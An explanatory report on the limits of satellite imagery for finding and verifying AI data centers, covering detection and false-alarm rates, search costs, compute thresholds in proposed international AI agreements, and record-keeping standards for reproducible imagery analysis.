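Inspectors can't visit a site until someone has found it. Most of the evidence so far concerns sites whose location analysts already knew, at least to within a county. Finding unlisted data centers is much harder because analysts have to rule out every other building in the area.

A webinar slide deck by CPR (2026) shows how much a known location helps. The user gives CPR's monitoring tool coordinates in a North Carolina county, and the tool fetches two 10-metre Sentinel-2 images of a square 6 km across, taken a year apart, for the analyst to compare. Epoch AI's search of Madison County covered an area equal to about 53 such squares. Covering the contiguous United States would take more than 220,000 squares, most of which would contain no data center.

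### How much Epoch AI has found

Epoch AI's estimate that its database covers 46 percent of deployed AI computing capacity is for 3 December 2026, and the range of 30 to 79 percent is a 90 percent interval. There is no complete list of data centers to compare the database with, so Epoch AI takes the total from its estimates of chip sales:

coverage = computing capacity at listed sites / computing capacity of all deployed AI chips

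Both numbers are estimates, and the wide interval for coverage makes the capacity of unlisted sites very uncertain. If the listed sites have exactly 46 units of capacity, the world total is 58 units at 79 percent coverage and 153 at 30 percent, so the unlisted sites have between 12 and 107 units.

Coverage is a share of capacity, so it differs from the detection rate, which is the share of sites that a search would find. A few large campuses can hold much of the capacity. If the world had five campuses with 200,000 H100-equivalents each and 1,000 sites with 1,000 each, a list of the five campuses would cover half the capacity but only 0.5 percent of the sites. The number of sites also depends on how a site is defined. Epoch AI counts buildings with the same owner or operator as one data center if they are less than roughly 10 km apart.

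Coverage is also a poor measure of how well satellite images reveal unlisted sites, because Epoch AI usually learns of a site from company announcements, news reports, other databases or social media before it looks at any images. Some of the capacity it doesn't cover may be easy to find, since Epoch AI prioritizes large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. It also acknowledges that the many data centers below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing.

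In *How to Catch a GPU*, Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten report that the facilities listed in earlier Epoch AI data housed 15 percent of 20.2 million AI chips. That is a share of chips, while the 46 percent is a share of capacity, so the difference between them doesn't measure progress in searching.

Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of those chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, but it is a very loose one, ten times the size of a cluster they already consider difficult to hide. It also assumes that chips with a known owner are in a known place.

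Researchers could estimate an image search's detection rate by comparing its results with an independently compiled list. Suppose an image search of one state finds 60 data centers, a search of its permits finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The image search has found 30 of the 50 sites with permits, or 60 percent, which suggests that the state has about 100 data centers. The detection rate is probably too high and the total too low, because large sites are easier to find by either method, so the lists would overlap more than they would by chance.

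### A classifier and its test

In 2025, Joshua Clymer published software that classifies satellite images by whether they show a data center. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every site above 10 MW in the available sample and missed all four below that size. The missed sites had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW, and one of the smallest was a university cluster.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centers above 10 MW and may miss smaller ones. But the sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the results don't show where in that range the classifier starts to fail. Four misses are also weak evidence that it can't find small sites, since a classifier that finds half of them would miss four in a row one time in 16.

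The perfect score on large sites is hard to interpret because Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many they tested. If there were ten, the true detection rate could be as low as 74 percent at 95 percent confidence. With 100 sites, the lower bound would be 97 percent. It also matters whether the test sites resembled those used to train the software. Companies repeat their designs, so a classifier trained on one Amazon hall might recognise the next but fail on a Chinese campus with an indoor substation.

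Koopmanschap and Barten give no false-alarm rate either. Without one, a perfect detection rate means little, because software that labelled every building a data center would also detect every data center.

Overall accuracy can make a classifier look better than it is. *Identifying Data Centers from Satellite Imagery* (Buskirk, 2016), a thesis at South Dakota State University, selected the settings of an earlier classifier by accuracy, the share of images it labelled correctly. This makes sense if data centers appear in a large share of the images, but in a real search they are very rare. If a million buildings included 1,000 data centers, software that never found any would be 99.9 percent accurate.

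### False alarms in a large search

A classifier that wrongly flags 1 percent of buildings that are not data centers will produce about 10,000 false alarms if it examines a million buildings. For comparison, Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide (a 70 percent interval). That estimate is probably an undercount because it lacks some corporate and Chinese facilities.

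The table makes the generous assumption that all of these data centers are among the million buildings and that the classifier finds every one.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Flagged buildings that are data centers, if there are 335 | If there are 1,325 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 3% | 12% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 25% | 57% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 77% | 93% |

Many of the data centers the search found would already be on a list. If nine in ten were, removing them would leave between 34 and 133 new data centers among the 10,000 false alarms, and some of those new data centers would do no AI work. A bigger search would also produce more false alarms, since the United States alone has millions of commercial buildings.

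Analysts working from images could still manage ten thousand false alarms. At five minutes each, one person could check them all in about 830 hours, or five months of full-time work. Archived 30-centimetre images would cost roughly $200,000 at SkyWatch's prices, if each order covered one square kilometre. But sharper images won't settle every case, because some other buildings have the same equipment as data centers.

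Electricity records could remove some of the false alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining them with images and describe the two kinds of evidence as independent. If each test wrongly flagged 1 percent of buildings and the errors were independent, only about 100 buildings in a million would be wrongly flagged by both. But both of their lists of lookalikes include hospitals, hotels and supermarkets, because these can have rooftop chillers and steady power demand, so the number would be higher than 100.

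### Searching a whole country

Development Seed, which mapped high-voltage towers for the World Bank, had to handle tens of millions of images for each country. The towers become recognisable at about 50 centimetres per pixel, the resolution the Federation of American Scientists recommends for most features of a data center. At SkyWatch's archive prices, 50-centimetre images would cost $19,000 to $27,000 for Madison County and, before any discount, $80 million to $112 million for the contiguous United States.

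A cheaper search would first use free Sentinel-2 images to find large buildings and cleared land, then use sharper images only for the candidates. A map of power lines could narrow the search further, since Epoch AI finds that almost every AI data center eventually connects to the grid.

*Global Renewables Watch* (2025) shows that a worldwide search is possible for some kinds of infrastructure. It maps commercial solar farms and onshore wind turbines from high-resolution images taken in the second quarter of 2024, and dates their construction as far back as October 2017. It trains its models on sites labelled in OpenStreetMap and uses another model to filter out false positives, though according to the paper this filtering still takes considerable labour.

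Data centers are harder to identify than solar farms, which have a distinctive surface, because a data hall can have the same roof as a warehouse. There are also few large data centers to train a detector on. Labelling every one above 10 MW would give at most 1,325 examples by Pilz and Heim's estimate, many of them built to the same designs.

The Federation of American Scientists doubts that finding even hyperscale sites from scratch is feasible, because their buildings may be too generic. It calls automated detection "primarily conceptual" and says this approach would need many training images and a specially trained model.

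The software already exists, as Clymer's classifier and SemiAnalysis's commercial model show. But searching a country is much harder than recognising data centers in a prepared set of images. The published results for Clymer's classifier don't show that it could search a country, so the Federation's caution about searching is justified.

One of the Federation's reasons is that a completed data center changes little, so an analyst has few changes to notice. During construction, however, a large area of bare earth can appear within weeks, and Epoch AI spotted the Madison County site from such a clearing. A search for new clearings would have far fewer candidates than a search of all existing buildings, but it would miss data centers in older buildings, such as Colossus, which xAI put in a former factory.

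### What remains visible at smaller sizes

Koopmanschap and Barten compare facilities of three sizes to see at what size a data center stops looking unusual. The table's building statistics cover the United States, while its data center counts are worldwide.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Typical cooling equipment | How common it is elsewhere | Data centers of at least this power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
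| 10,000 | 10 MW | Rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Cooling towers on 3% of buildings up to 18,500 m² | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers on 3% of commercial buildings | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 100 kW | Small air-conditioning units | Packaged units on 43% of commercial buildings | 10,000 to 30,000 |

Based on Clymer's work, they expect the largest size, 10,000 H100-equivalents, to fit in about 2,000 square metres. They argue that a row of tall cooling towers would look out of place beside such a small building, whereas 43 percent of buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the chillers look like those on a hospital or a mid-sized office. At 100, the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container and has no distinctive exterior features.

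Cooling towers and central chillers are equally rare, at 3 percent of the buildings in each comparison, so the percentages don't explain why detection should become so much harder between 10,000 and 1,000 H100-equivalents. The argument works only if an image also shows that the towers are unusually large for the building. An analyst who flagged every small building with a cooling tower would get about 30,000 alarms per million buildings, three times as many as in the 1 percent example.

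Large data centers don't always have cooling towers. Stargate Abilene uses air-cooled chillers for buildings of more than 100 MW. Its long rows of chillers make the campus easy to recognise, but a 10 MW building would need only about eight of the same machines.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000 figure rests on a single study. They think one study is enough to show that detection at that size is possible, but not to establish the smallest size that a better search could detect. Intelligence agencies may also have abilities that published research doesn't reflect. This all assumes nobody is trying to hide the facility. They say that if somebody is, even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out with full confidence.

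The 10,000 figure will also go out of date as newer chips do more computing per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* describes a site where 16 MW supports 20,000 H100-equivalents, so 10,000 would need only 8 MW. If satellites can find only sites above 10 MW, a site just below that limit could hold about 51,000 H100-equivalents at the ratio Epoch AI forecasts for Google's fifth building in Omaha.

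### Satellites in proposed AI agreements

Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include satellite surveillance to find computing capacity outside an agreement's control. Several of the eight regulate clusters far too small for satellites to find. The table converts the thresholds in three of these to H100-equivalents, assuming that the thresholds refer to 8-bit operations. The three are *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and colleagues; *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues; and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, which doesn't rely on satellites.

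| Proposal | What happens above the threshold | Threshold | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Monitoring | 16 H100s | 16 |
| Miotti and colleagues | Licensing | 10¹⁷ operations per second | 51 |
| Aguirre | Licensing | 10¹⁸ operations per second | 505 |
| Miotti and colleagues | Prohibition | 10¹⁹ operations per second | 5,050 |
| Aguirre | Prohibition | 10²⁰ operations per second | 50,500 |

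Of these rules, only Aguirre's prohibition starts above 10,000 H100-equivalents. The lowest threshold is 16 H100s, which fit in two servers. Satellites could therefore find the largest violations of most of these rules but could not rule out smaller ones.

Inspectors enforcing an agreement might not need to keep searching indefinitely. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, they would only have to search for chips made before the agreement began. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls, finding hidden capacity will be the first part of enforcement to become unworkable.

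Wasil and colleagues' proposal is the most optimistic about satellites. They classify satellite observation as a "national technical means", a method a country can use without the other side's permission, and expect machine learning to improve it considerably. They also suggest that commercial images with sub-metre resolution could reveal the movement of computing equipment. But at that resolution, an analyst might see a truck at a loading bay but could not tell whether it carried AI servers or other cargo.

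Most of their precedents involve checking what is already known. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses satellite images to evaluate what countries report about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections. Another precedent is the Open Nuclear Network's discovery of new tunnelling at Lop Nur, a known Chinese nuclear test site. These are good reasons to use satellites to monitor declared data centers, but they provide little evidence about whether satellites can find undeclared ones.

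In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Lisa Thiergart rate visual and infrared satellite surveillance as highly feasible, but say it may not distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings, or AI data centers from ordinary ones. The rating is therefore best read as a judgement that countries could start taking the pictures soon, though they would still face false alarms.

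*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, gives satellites a smaller role. It proposes six main layers of verification, such as security features in chips and whistleblower programmes, and lists satellites among 15 supplementary mechanisms, which Baker and colleagues consider either too limited in scope or too easy to circumvent to rely on alone. Satellites would mainly be used to identify suspect sites for inspection. Lennart Heim, who also doubted that satellites could track computing power, is a co-author.

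False alarms are a much bigger problem for inspectors than for desk analysts because inspections are scarce. New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed 18 on-site inspections a year, according to Wasil and colleagues. At that rate, inspectors would need more than 550 years to visit 10,000 flagged buildings. Analysts would first have to narrow the list to a handful of strong candidates, with help from electricity records, chip sales or informants.

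If a country declared its existing data centers, inspectors could remove those sites from the list of alarms and use them to test the classifier on the country's own building designs. Wasil and colleagues suggest that commitments like those in the START treaties could provide for such data exchanges and protect satellite observation from interference.

In New START, each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means and not to use concealment that would impede verification by them. A similar rule for AI would make an attempt to hide a data center a violation in itself, so the other side could object without first proving what was inside. Negotiators would have to define concealment, because even an ordinary roof hides a data center's chips. They would also have to decide whether the rule protected commercial satellites, which Epoch AI and other independent researchers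 depend on. New START is a precedent only for the wording, because it has expired and, according to the Federation of American Scientists, was the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons.

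## Recording the work so that others can check it

Before inspectors use one of their few visits on a flagged building, they would want a second analyst to repeat the work that flagged it. Along with the annotated picture, that analyst needs a record of which image it came from, what the first analyst ruled out, and how they calculated any numbers.

The most detailed general guidance comes from human rights investigations. The United Nations human rights office (OHCHR) and the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020) for people collecting online evidence that may end up in court. Investigators who follow it document every step and describe their methods in enough detail for others to replicate them. The Protocol deliberately avoids specific technologies, and its instructions on collecting and reporting evidence don't mention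 catalogue numbers, pixel sizes or viewing angles. Analysts have to look to the practice of satellite companies and mapping agencies for those details.

### What a record should contain

For each image, the record should give the provider, catalogue number, capture time in UTC, ground sampling distance, viewing angle and processing. The catalogue number lets another analyst order the same scene. OHCHR asks for a unique identifier for each digital item and any metadata embedded in the file. Satellite companies supply much of this information with the image, so the easiest way to record it is to keep the supplier's metadata file. Planet Labs' *Combined Imagery Product Spec* (2018), for example, defines metadata as delivered data that describe an image's content and context and can be used for analysis.

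The viewing angle is easy to overlook but can change a count. A satellite that photographs a building at an angle can't see a strip of ground on its far side:

width of hidden strip = building height × tan(angle from vertical)

A 20-metre hall seen from 25° off vertical hides a strip of ground 9.3 metres wide behind it, enough to conceal a row of chillers. The angle also affects the resolution. A pixel that covers 34 centimetres when the satellite looks straight down covers roughly 39 by 45 centimetres at 30°. The record should therefore give the resolution of the actual image rather than the satellite's advertised resolution.

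Processing matters because a poor merge of the colour and black-and-white images can produce fringes like those of a turning fan. OHCHR tells investigators to keep the original file unaltered, work only on copies, and document any processing.

For a location, the record should give the coordinates, the matching features, any contradictory features and the rejected candidates. Numbering the features identically on the photograph and the map lets a reader check each match. The Protocol doesn't require this numbering, but it provides a clearer basis for the other items. OHCHR asks investigators to test several hypotheses, report evidence against a finding, and be able to explain the steps they took or did not take. It also considers recording every search result unduly burdensome. In Madison County, that would mean listing any other sites that Epoch AI seriously considered, but not every clearing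 its researchers scrolled past.

The analyst needs a full record of both images that bracket a date. The Protocol has no rule about brackets, but OHCHR asks for any gaps or uncertainties that could affect a finding, and the time between the two images is such a gap. The analyst should also note whether the earlier image clearly shows that the change had not yet happened or is too coarse or cloudy to tell.

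To check a measurement, a second analyst needs the first analyst's outline, the likely error in pixels, the equipment class, the model version and the assumptions. OHCHR asks for a record of the tools and software used, with version numbers for automated monitoring tools, and says that assumptions must be labelled as such. Recording the pixel error follows mapping practice. According to USGS's *Joint Agency Commercial Imagery Evaluation (JACIE) Best Practices*, sensors must be calibrated so that their measurements are accurate and precise enough for the purpose. Calibration does not account for errors in drawing the outline, which the analyst can estimate by drawing it several times.

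Analysts should record what they saw along with the equipment class. Harvard Humanitarian Initiative's *Satellite Imagery Interpretation Guide* does this for camps of displaced people, identifying shelters and other objects by their dimensions, colours and shapes. Recording only "cooling towers" at Microsoft's Wisconsin site would have hidden Epoch AI's mistake, whereas "fans about six metres across, type inferred from their size" would have shown readers what to question.

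### A record for Stargate New Mexico

Stargate New Mexico is a campus under construction in Santa Teresa. Oracle will own its chips and OpenAI will use them. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026), no building there appeared operational on 22 June 2026. The table is a record of this claim, filled in from Epoch AI's written entry. Labels on the images may supply some of the missing items.

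| Item | What the written entry gives |
|---|---|
| Claim | No buildings appear operational, 22 June 2026 |
| Reasons | No completed roofs or signs of active cooling |
| Location | Santa Teresa, New Mexico; coordinates missing |
| Features | Earthworks, several graded building pads, a large solar array, water storage basins and two cleared areas in the west; not numbered |
| Contradictory features, rejected candidates | Missing |
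| Image provider, catalogue number | Missing |
| Capture time | Latest image dated 21 June 2026; time of day and time zone missing |
| Ground sampling distance | "High-res"; figure missing |
| Viewing angle, processing | Missing |
| Previous observation | 6 February 2026: foundations starting for Buildings B and D, work beginning on modular chiller plants |
| Later observation | None |
| Outlines, pixel error | Missing |
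| Equipment class | Cooling listed as "Unknown" |
| Model version | Missing, but not needed for a current capacity of 0 MW |
| Assumptions | Completion at the end of 2028, a year after the date in a stormwater permit |
| Analyst | Missing |
| Last update | 31 July 2026; description of changes missing |

The claim is dated one day after the latest image, and Epoch AI doesn't explain why. The later date may be when someone wrote the note. Time zones would explain the difference only if the satellite passed after 6 p.m. local time, because New Mexico is six hours behind UTC in summer. One day makes no difference to this claim, but it could have mattered at Ajman, where the image supporting Khazna's claim to have broken ground was taken the day before the announcement.

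The lack of completed roofs is a much stronger reason for the claim than the lack of active cooling. A second analyst could probably check the roofs with a free Sentinel-2 image. Cooling is harder to assess because Epoch AI lists its type as unknown, and air-cooled chillers may show no sign of running.

Epoch AI adds that the finding is consistent with its projected completion in 2028, but this is partly circular. Epoch AI reached that projection by adding a year to the end-of-construction date in the stormwater permit, 31 December 2027, partly because of the state of the site.

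Temporary buildings also need to be ruled out, because Meta has installed chips in tents, but the entry doesn't mention looking for any. The claim is still very probably right. Foundation work on two of the main buildings had only begun in February, and Cleanview reports that there was still no vertical construction in April. Cleanview is not a fully independent source on this campus, because it takes its capacity figure from Epoch AI.

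The missing details would matter more for a harder judgement. Epoch AI, for example, concluded from coloured fringes in an image that Building 5 at Huawei's Horinger campus was running. To check this, a second analyst would need the exact image, the processing steps and the location of the fans.

Some of the entry's figures are also easier to reproduce than others, because Epoch AI has published more of the calculation behind them. The entry gives a projected cost of $66.3 billion for 1,750 MW of IT power. Epoch AI assumes a cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, which gives $66.5 billion, so the two agree apart from rounding. The entry doesn't explain how Epoch AI arrived at 1,750 MW. It is exactly the 2.45 GW of fuel cells planned for the site divided by 1.4, the default peak PUE, so that may be the calculation, which the entry could state in one line.

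### What analysts publish now

The Federation of American Scientists prints coordinates, dates and image owners under its satellite figures. Most of the images come from Google Earth, so readers can look for the same pictures there for free. The federation gives the coordinates for Ajman to a hundredth of an arcsecond, or about 30 centimetres, which is precise enough to identify the site.

The captions don't include catalogue numbers or viewing angles, and the Federation notes that Google doesn't display the exact resolution. The Federation also names two separate products, Google Earth Pro and Google Earth Engine, as sources of its Ajman images, so a reader may have to try both.

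Epoch AI publishes its formulas, a spreadsheet comparing its cooling model with reference values, and a notebook for its estimate of global coverage. It outlines each type of equipment in a different colour in its annotated images, and it describes its error at the Wisconsin site. Its captions are less complete. For example, the captions for the Madison County search credit Google Earth but don't give the date of the image.

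The Federation points out that Epoch AI's methodology does not detail how to analyse the imagery itself. Epoch AI lists the features that distinguish a data center from a warehouse, but doesn't explain how to tell a cooling tower from a dry cooler with equally large fans. A reader can therefore check the arithmetic more easily than whether the equipment was identified correctly. The Federation's own guide fills part of this gap.

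The wording of a finding also affects whether others can check it. In March 2026, Epoch AI described Buildings 5 to 8 at Stargate Abilene as roofed "but not yet confirmed operational". That is more careful than calling them idle, because it leaves open whether any servers were running. A record should distinguish a building that shows signs of being unfinished from one for which the analyst has no evidence either way.

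### Sharing evidence when the image is under licence

An analyst often can't give the image file to the person checking the work, because commercial licences typically allow the buyer to publish a picture with a credit but not to pass on the original file. Terms vary by seller, so the record should state which licence applies. OHCHR also asks investigators to get permission for any material that belongs to others.

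Analysts can usually publish their own data. Epoch AI's *Frontier Data Centers* (2025) offers its database as a downloadable file that anyone may reuse with credit. That permission might not extend to the images, since many carry a copyright notice from Airbus or a credit to another supplier.

If the record includes the catalogue number, a second analyst can buy the same scene. At SkyWatch's archive prices, a 30-centimetre image of a campus the size of Stargate Abilene would cost about $67 to $79. The first analyst can also publish the outlines as a list of coordinates, which contains none of the supplier's pixels and can be laid over any image of the site. A free Sentinel-2 image from the same week may be enough to check large changes, such as a new roof.

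OHCHR recommends calculating a file's hash when collecting it. A hash is a short code that will almost certainly change if anyone alters the file. A court or reviewer who later gets access to the image can use the hash to confirm that it is the file the analyst saved. A hash is less useful for comparing two purchases of the same scene, because the supplier may crop or process each order differently, which would give the files different hashes.

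International courts sometimes rely on summaries of images. Under the Leiden Guidelines' *Aerial and Satellite Images*, a party with a very large number of images may submit an expert report that summarises them. A court can call the expert to explain the report, but readers of a website have only what the analyst has published, which is a good reason to publish the outlines and measurements along with the conclusion.

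### Checks that would expose mistakes

Although a complete record makes errors easier to find, someone still has to look for them. OHCHR recommends peer review to reduce bias, but reviewers ordinarily see the first analyst's answer and may be inclined to agree with it.

In a blind second reading, the reviewer gets the image and the question but not the first analyst's answer. For New Mexico, the question might be "Which of these buildings have complete roofs?" The reviewer should not see Epoch AI's projected opening date either, because they would then know what to expect. They would write down an answer and their reasons before comparing notes with the first analyst. Cleanview's account of the site doesn't count as a blind reading because Cleanview used Epoch AI's work.

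When the two readings differ, the analysts should publish the disagreement. Some courts have a procedure, informally called "hot-tubbing", in which two expert witnesses jointly set out what they agree and disagree on. ISS Tracker's *Satellite Evidence in the Courtroom* describes a project that borrowed the idea for satellite evidence processed by AI. The procedure would also suit two analysts who disagree about whether a machine is a cooling tower.

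Neither Epoch AI's methodology nor the Federation's guide reports how often two analysts agree. Talreja and colleagues measured agreement between expert GeoGuessr players, but their measurement can't substitute for that figure because it concerns the reasons the players gave for their guesses.

Anyone who measures agreement should allow for chance. Suppose two analysts each judge 10 of the same 100 buildings to be running, but only four buildings are on both lists. They agree on 88 buildings, the four running ones and 84 others, which sounds good. But two people who each picked 10 buildings at random would agree on 82 on average. A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

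kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here it is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance.

Two analysts can also agree because they share the same mistaken belief, for example that large fans always mean a cooling tower. To catch this, a coordinator can mix in sites with known answers without telling the analysts which ones they are. These should include difficult cases, such as large dry coolers, warehouses with rooftop machinery and finished halls without power. The test also needs enough known sites, because an analyst who gets 20 out of 20 right could still have an error rate of up to 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

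In *Raising standards*, Puccioni and Ashdown describe concern among practitioners about the lack of professional standards for open-source imagery analysts. They discuss possible solutions, including professional associations that would review and accredit imagery analysis. Such an association could run blind tests for several organisations at once, which would make it easier to find reviewers who had not worked on the original analysis.

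The third check is a dated log of revisions that gives the old value, the new value and the reason for each change. OHCHR asks investigators to correct their mistakes, ideally through a formal system for reporting errors and issuing corrections. Epoch AI still shows its earlier observations of the New Mexico site, which is a good start, but it doesn't say what it changed in the July update.

A log could also explain differences between published figures. Cleanview cites an Epoch AI projection of 2.2 GW for New Mexico. Epoch AI's current figure is 1.75 GW of IT power, which would be 2.45 GW of facility power at the default peak PUE. Epoch AI may have revised its projection or used a different PUE for this site. It also says it has refined its models over time, so an estimate can change even when nothing at the site has. Listing the model version with each estimate would let readers distinguish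 changes in the model from changes at the site.

Until such logs exist, anyone who cites an online database should save a copy. For evidence that may go to court, OHCHR's minimum is the web address, the page's source code and a full-page capture showing the date and time. Epoch AI's suggested citation includes the access date, but that helps later readers only if somebody saved that day's version.

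### How the International Atomic Energy Agency uses images

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, has long used commercial satellite images alongside countries' declarations and its own inspections. The images help it plan visits, including some to check that a facility matches its declared design, according to the IAEA's *Information collection and evaluation*.

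Images are only a small part of this work. In 2014, the agency analysed more than 400 satellite images but carried out more than 2,700 inspections and design checks (IAEA, 2015). It also collected more than 900 nuclear material and environmental samples and could draw on almost a million entries in countries' material accounts. The agency may well use more images now.

Images matter most where inspectors can't go. *Completing the picture* (Quevenco, 2016) quotes Karen Steinmaus, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) section responsible for imagery analysis, calling them an important component of verifying a country's declarations. IAEA inspectors have had no access to North Korea since April 2009, so the agency has had to rely on images and other public information. According to Hiroshima for Peace, its director general reported in September 2022 that without access the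 agency could not confirm whether the facilities were operating or what they were for. An outside analyst who calls a data center operational from images alone is therefore claiming more than the IAEA was willing to claim about North Korea's nuclear sites. The claim may be right, but the analyst should label it as a judgement in the record.

Outside organisations can contribute to this kind of monitoring. Open Nuclear Network's *Strengthening Nuclear Test Ban Monitoring and Verification* uses commercial images and other public information in four case studies of nuclear test sites. Countries and organisations volunteer a very small part of the IAEA's information. The agency validates what they volunteer and compares it with its other information, then raises any questions with the country concerned, whose declarations may turn out to be wrong or incomplete.

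If a future AI agency worked the same way, an outside finding could start an inquiry but would not establish a violation by itself. The agency would need the image's catalogue number to obtain the original, and the coordinates and outlines to repeat the analysis. It would also need something to compare the finding with. Countries don't yet declare their AI data centers as they declare nuclear material, so the nearest substitutes are permits, utility records and company statements.

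Outside analysts can already take the last step by asking the operator for a response before they publish. The response may be self-serving, but it can also be testable. In Memphis, the mayor said that most of xAI's turbines were only in storage, which the Southern Environmental Law Center could check with a thermal camera.
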